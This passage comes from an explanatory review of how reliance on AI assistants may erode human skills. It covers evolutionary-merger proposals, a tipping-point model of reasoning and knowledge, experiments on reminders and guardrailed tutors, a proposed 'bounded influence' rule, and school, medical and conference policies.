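In 2025, Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg made the bolder proposal that people and AI could one day form a single "evolutionary individual", a unit on which natural selection acts as a whole (summarised in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, 2025). Such mergers have happened before, as when two ancient microbes combined to produce the complex cells that make up all animals and plants. The idea is still speculative, but Rainey and Hochberg see early signs of another merger in AI's influence on whom people meet and which jobs they get, and in people's growing dependence on it.

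For selection to act on a combination of person and AI, the combination would have to reproduce and pass on its traits. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) proposed a simple way this could happen, in which each child receives a device with algorithms copied from the parents' devices. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) compares this route with two others. In the first, AI systems would reproduce by themselves and form partnerships with people, as separate species do. In the second, they would never reproduce but would last so long that they change which people have children. Today's models are closest to this last kind, which would affect human evolution without creating a new individual.

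AI that families handed down could change much faster than genes, because people could alter it substantially in a single generation. But selection depends on differences between families that last across generations. If most children get the same few assistants, and companies update everyone's at once, the AI children inherit will carry little that is specific to their parents.

Companies may be a more plausible case. Firms compete but don't normally reproduce. Rainey suggests that if an AI system stored a firm's routines, training methods and accumulated knowledge, its owners could copy the system to start similar firms with new staff. The market would then favour the combinations of business and AI that spread best, and those firms would probably keep the employees who followed the AI's routines. This could happen within a working lifetime, without any genetic change.

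Rainey also warns that the partner that starts a merger may not end up in control. One of the two microbes became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy but has lost most of its genes. People could end up in a similar position.

Others doubt that close dependence creates a new individual. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* argues that human societies may have gone through major transitions without becoming evolutionary individuals. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) accepts Rainey and Hochberg's question but adds that even a true evolutionary individual might not have a single mind. For example, a driver may be unable to find the way without satellite navigation, but the device remains an outside support. In Shi's view, a shared mind would need memories that the person and the AI maintain and revise together and can use for many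 purposes, and nobody has demonstrated this.

### Two tipping points within one life

Jolakoski and colleagues ask whether a loss could become irreversible much sooner, within one person's life. Their model tracks that person's reasoning ability, meaning how well she handles unfamiliar problems, and her acquired knowledge. Reasoning helps her learn, and knowledge gives her something to reason with. Without AI, her reasoning settles at about 88 and her knowledge at about 105 on a scale like that of IQ tests, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

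AI can strengthen or weaken these processes, and its effect grows as it becomes more capable relative to people. Jolakoski and colleagues show that the result depends on the balance. In one example, AI makes reasoning ability fade faster but also helps the person turn reasoning into knowledge. The table gives the changes for three sizes of that help, measured as the most AI could add to the original link:

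| Help in turning reasoning into knowledge | Reasoning | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | −5.8 points | −4.1 points |
| 70% | −2.1 points | +3.4 points |
| 120% | +2.3 points | +12.2 points |

The first tipping point can occur when AI weakens that link instead, perhaps because the person lets it do the thinking while she studies. She learns less, and knowing less makes her reason worse. Until AI reaches a certain capability, both abilities settle at lower levels and recover from small setbacks. Beyond that point, no stable level remains and they keep falling. If AI affects nothing else, this tipping point appears only when AI's greatest possible effect on the link is at least 1.23 times as strong as the link itself.

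At the second tipping point, the abilities stop settling and begin to swing up and down. This happens only if AI reverses one of the links, so that the more a person knows, the less she reasons for herself. As her reasoning declines, she learns less and her knowledge shrinks, which lets her reasoning recover. If AI also weakens the forces that normally damp these swings, they never die out. In Jolakoski and colleagues' example, one cycle takes about 31 years and reasoning ability ranges from 9 to 43. Even the top of that range is almost four standard deviations below average, so the example is better evidence of how the equations behave than of how people would.

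Jolakoski and colleagues chose the strength of AI's effects rather than estimating it from data. They call irreversible decline "a modeling hypothesis and an open empirical question". Their model also follows one typical person, with no teachers or children, so it can't show what the next generation would inherit.

### What would make a loss hard to reverse?

In both models, a society or person that has passed the first kind of tipping point may not recover even if AI's influence returns to its earlier level. By then, knowledge may be so low that it keeps declining under conditions it would once have withstood.

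Outside the models, much depends on whether a skill disappears everywhere at once. A company that has lost its last good report writer can hire one from a rival, unless its rivals adopted similar assistants around the same time and also stopped training people. Even with a teacher, recruits need time to practise. A manager who expects two reports a week has already filled that time with work, and nobody will ask for it back if everyone has forgotten what the skill was good for.

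Researchers can already measure some early signs. They could count how many problems with newly released software get a public answer within a month. This would be a better measure than the total number of questions on a public site, which mixes new problems with old ones. Ide recommends tracking which firms and mentors junior workers move to, since the number of entry-level jobs can stay the same while the quality of training falls.

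Companies could also have staff work without AI for a few weeks each year and record how long they take to return to their old standard. In the model by Jolakoski and colleagues, recovery slows as the first tipping point approaches, and takes roughly twice as long once three quarters of the remaining distance to that point has been covered. They caution that this is a theoretical prediction, not yet a monitoring tool, because the model leaves out differences between people and random fluctuations. But even if the model is wrong, it would be worrying if recovery took one week this year and three weeks the next.

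The simplest sign of whether a skill is being passed on may be the age of the youngest person who can do the job without AI. If the youngest analyst who passes an unaided test is 31 this year, 32 next year and 33 the year after, no newcomers are learning the skill. The company can then work out when the last employee who can teach it will retire.

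## Can the environment be rebuilt, and by whom?

If the insurance company finds that its youngest capable report writer is 33, it still has time to act. Its analysts could practise without AI on their own initiative, the assistant's developer could leave them more of the work, or the company could require some reports to be written without AI. Rebuilding the environment depends mostly on users under the adaptation view, on whoever controls users' surroundings under the erosion view, and largely on the developers who decide what models learn from users' reactions under the feedback view.

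### Users who notice their own reliance

The simplest remedy is regular practice without AI, such as writing one report a month from a blank page. Airline pilots already get similar advice about flying by hand. But nobody seems to have run a trial of scheduled practice for people who depend on AI assistants, so we don't know how much they would need or whether they would keep it up.

People who depend on AI may not see the need to rebuild the environment. In the logic-puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, people scored higher with AI than they did alone afterwards. An analyst who judges her skill by her assisted reports could therefore overestimate it.

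Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, tested whether reminders would help. In an online experiment, 704 adults in the UK practised ten fraction problems and then solved six more without AI. During practice, most of them had an assistant that gave guidance by default and the complete answer only if they asked for it.

After each practice problem, some participants read a short message about how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their own practice and what to notice about their understanding next time. The message didn't tell them to ask for less help. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had used no AI or only guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer. The points had no cash value.

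| Group | Asked for complete answer | Correct in practice | Correct alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | n/a | 68% | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 77% | 62% |
| Assistant and messages | 13% | 79% | 67% |
| Assistant and points | 15% | 74% | 58% |
| Assistant, messages and points | 10% | 78% | 64% |

Across the groups with an assistant, the messages roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a complete answer and raised the odds of solving a final problem by about half, without lowering practice scores. The messages seem to have worked by reducing requests on consecutive problems. About as many people asked for at least one complete answer with the messages as without. But after asking for one, people who got messages asked again on the next problem 56% of the time, compared with 70% for the others.

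This is promising but weak evidence. Maier and colleagues used one-sided tests, which count only an effect in the predicted direction. With two-sided tests, both results would narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance. Participants took the final test straight after practice, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would keep limiting their requests once the messages stopped. The messages also didn't make them better at predicting their own scores. Having the assistant did no clear harm in this experiment, so there was little harm for the messages to prevent.

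The points made people use the assistant less but didn't significantly reduce requests for complete answers or improve final scores. Wu and colleagues also found that people asked for less help when it cost more. A price may discourage people from asking for any help, including hints that would have taught them something.

Reminders would probably help the insurance analyst less. The participants only had to practise fractions, while she has a deadline and a manager who expects two reports a week. She would already know that the assistant had written her last five drafts, and she could act on a reminder only if she had time to spare, which people with the least power at work are least likely to have.

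### A limit on how far a system may change people

A developer can change an assistant for all its users at once. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose a "bounded influence" rule, which limits how much an AI system may change what people want. They don't try to eliminate this influence because they think some of it is unavoidable and often good. The rule is one of several constraints on a system that otherwise tries to improve its users' well-being.

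The rule compares a person's expected preferences under the system with her expected preferences under a baseline, such as having no system or having a human tutor. If θₜ stands for her preferences at time t, the gap at that time is

Δₜ = d(expected θₜ with the system, expected θₜ with the baseline),

where d is a measure of distance. The system passes if no single gap exceeds one cap and the sum of all the gaps stays within another.

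Take the student who came to like ready answers, and suppose that the change is now more gradual. She starts by rating them at 0.3, and with the assistant we expect her rating to rise to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 over three months. Let the cap be 0.25 for any one month and 0.5 for the total. The result depends on what would have happened otherwise:

| Baseline | Expected ratings under the baseline | Monthly gaps | Total | Result |
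|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.60 | Fails |
| Human tutor | 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 | 0.90 | Fails |
| Rival assistant | 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.15 | Passes |

The assistant and the student are the same in every row, so a company could pass by comparing its product with a competitor's that changes people almost as much. If every company did this, users' preferences could drift far without any product breaking the rule.

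Using no assistant as the baseline would prevent this, but that baseline becomes harder to observe as AI spreads. A recruit who has never opened an assistant may still have learned from templates and colleagues that an assistant influenced. The baseline can also be the wrong standard. Suppose a good tutoring program reduced the student's liking for ready answers from 0.3 to 0. The gap of 0.3 would exceed the cap, because the rule measures only the size of the gap, not its direction. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when people's existing preferences involve harm, as in addiction. They suggest that in education the right comparison may be a human tutor, but they leave the choice open.

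Another of their constraints might prevent some bad influence that this one allows, because it requires that people, looking back, not wish the system had behaved differently. But it relies on the preferences they have at the end, so the student who has come to love ready answers would approve of how the system behaved.

The formula also allows some changes that it seems meant to prevent. Kanwal and Tran intend the cap on each gap to limit the speed of change, but it limits only the distance from the baseline. The student's rating could stay at 0.3 for two months, jump to 0.55 in the third and still pass against the no-assistant baseline. Averages can hide changes too. If the assistant is equally likely to move her rating to 0.6 or to 0, her expected rating remains 0.3 and the gap is zero, although her rating is certain to change.

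Even with an agreed baseline, developers would have to infer preferences from what people do and say, and the way they ask affects the answer. People look more favourably on a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. A company could estimate the average difference in preferences by randomly giving some users the baseline, but it could never observe what a particular user would have wanted otherwise. Carroll and colleagues could make that comparison only because their users were simulated, so each one could be run under both conditions.

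Kanwal and Tran present the rule as a starting point and have not tested it. For now it is less useful for regulating a product than for showing that anyone who claims an assistant influences people too much has to choose what to compare it with.

### Would people use an assistant that held back?

Developers could also change how an assistant helps without having to measure anyone's preferences. Liu and colleagues say today's assistants fall short of a good mentor, who knows when not to help, and argue that developers should build systems that support people's long-term competence. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have learning modes that guide students instead of giving them solutions. But Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025) reported that ChatGPT's study mode was optional at launch, and a student who wants an answer can leave it off.

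OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a randomised study of more than 300 college students preparing for exams. Students with access to ChatGPT's study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics than those who used sources such as Google Search and YouTube without AI. In neuroscience the difference was not distinguishable from zero, though technical problems had reduced some students' study time. Nobody in the study used ordinary ChatGPT, so the results don't show that study mode teaches better than the version students would otherwise open. They also don't show whether students would choose study mode.

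Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails*, observed that choice in a programming course. The course's AI tutor explained concepts but withheld code unless students pressed a button marked "See Solution". Of 885 students, half pressed it for at least one of three problems and 14% pressed it for all three. Students in the bottom quarter of the class, who most needed the practice, were twice as likely as those in the top quarter to press it every time. Those who pressed it gave reasons such as being stuck, short of time or curious. Still, half the class never pressed the button, though their teachers had told them they could.

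Some students may stop using a tutor that has no such button. Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, randomly gave 132 programming students one of four AI tutors, none of which would write a complete solution. Two gave brief explanations and two only asked questions. One tutor of each type could also see the problem and the student's code. The questioning tutor that could see the code was rated lowest for helping students finish, at 3.5 out of 5, while the others got between 4.1 and 4.3. Perhaps students find questions more irritating when the tutor can already see their code. Of the students with this tutor, 23% also used another chatbot, compared with 9–15% in the other groups, but that is only seven students out of 30, so the difference could be due to chance. The students with this tutor also showed no better understanding afterwards than the others.

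A teacher's account in *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) fits these results. The teacher built a chatbot to question a class of about fifteen students. It worked very well for those willing to engage but was useless for those who wanted answers, because they could get them from an ordinary model in another browser tab.

Developers might keep more users by offering guidance first and the answer on request, as Maier and colleagues did. Among people who used that study's assistant without messages or points, fewer than 40% ever asked for a complete answer. In Liu and colleagues' second trial, which also used fractions, most of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. The two experiments differed in other ways, so the default may not explain the whole difference. Offering guidance first would be a poor default for someone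 who needs a finished document and doesn't want to learn how to write one.

### What developers say about dependence

Developers' published guidelines recognise this conflict but don't resolve it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its assistant to behave, says Claude should consider "the long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests" without being paternalistic. It also says Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and that being unhelpful has real downsides. If the analyst asks for yet another draft, concern for her future might lead Claude to suggest that she try the opening herself, while respect for her choice would lead it to write the draft. Claude has to judge which matters more, usually without information about whether she is losing a skill or cares about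 keeping it. The document acknowledges that training may not always produce the behaviour it describes.

OpenAI states in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it intends to optimise responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. This would rule out keeping people hooked for its own sake, but it is less clear what it means for a user who benefits from every draft today and loses a skill over three years.

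OpenAI also announced, in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models, and that models should support users' relationships with other people. Such tests could catch a model that encourages attachment, but they could miss the loss of skills such as report writing, which can happen without emotional attachment.

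OpenAI's research on learning comes closer to measuring the loss of skill. The company is developing measures of how long students persist with a difficult task and how far they direct their own studies, and is testing them with nearly 20,000 Estonian students over several months. Richardson and colleagues propose similar audits, which would record how much learners still attempt and revise themselves. If developers used such measures to decide which models to release, an assistant that finished every task but left its users less able to do the work themselves would no longer count as a success.

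### Rules for schools and professions

Institutions can make unaided ability count, which neither users nor developers can easily do. An exam board or employer can require people to show what they can do without AI, however good their assisted work is.

In medicine, *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, sets out the position of the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy. Doctors who use AI should have basic competence in standard procedures and should not base decisions on AI alone. In an anonymous vote, 93% of the experts agreed on the need for basic competence. Mori and colleagues concede that no evidence directly supports this requirement, and they make no recommendation about whether trainees should have AI from the start or only after learning the basics.

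They also recommend that hospitals monitor measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after introducing AI. This is sensible, but hospitals would need to include some examinations without AI, or they could miss a decline in their doctors' own skill.

Such rules could harm patients. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, only the less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, so withholding it from beginners would deny it to the patients who stand to gain most. An experienced colleague could repeat part of the examination with the AI switched on, which would protect the patient and let the trainee practise, but the examination would take longer.

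In September 2026 New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, announced bans on students' use of generative AI, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026). New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students. It is too early to know how either has affected learning.

The case for a ban is strongest for young children, who are still acquiring the skills that later skills depend on. But a school can enforce a ban only where teachers can see what pupils are doing. The teacher with the questioning chatbot concluded that, outside class, "'you may not use AI' is not a policy; it is a wish". A total ban also gives up the benefits of good use. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that the undergraduates who learned more with AI in Contractor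 and Reyes' trial gained 0.27 standard deviations on unaided tests. That result may not apply to children, but it is a reason not to assume that a ban does learners no harm.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, lets authors and reviewers use AI but asks authors to show that they understand their results. Its programme committee wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under experimental rules for the 2027 conference, submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. Nobody may submit more than five papers.

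These rules preserve the benefit of AI, since a correct and important proof is valuable whether a person or an AI found it. But a video is an imperfect test, because an author can rehearse a script an AI wrote. Live questions are harder to prepare for. The teacher with the questioning chatbot now has students defend their work in individual conversations. This is practical for a class of fifteen but would be much harder for STOC, whose public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026. Explaining a proof is also a different skill from finding one, so an author could pass even a demanding interview while losing the ability to do research alone.

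The insurance company could borrow from all of these rules. It could require recruits to write reports unaided before they get the assistant, and have every analyst write one report in ten without it and defend the other nine in person. If an unaided report takes twice as long, ten reports would take as much time as eleven do now, not counting the in-person defences. That is a modest amount of extra time for keeping the skill, but a rival that doesn't spend it can charge less. A professional body or regulator could remove that advantage by setting the same requirements for every insurer. It would first have to decide which skills are worth the extra time, and any skill it left out would depend on analysts who cared enough to practise it in their own time.
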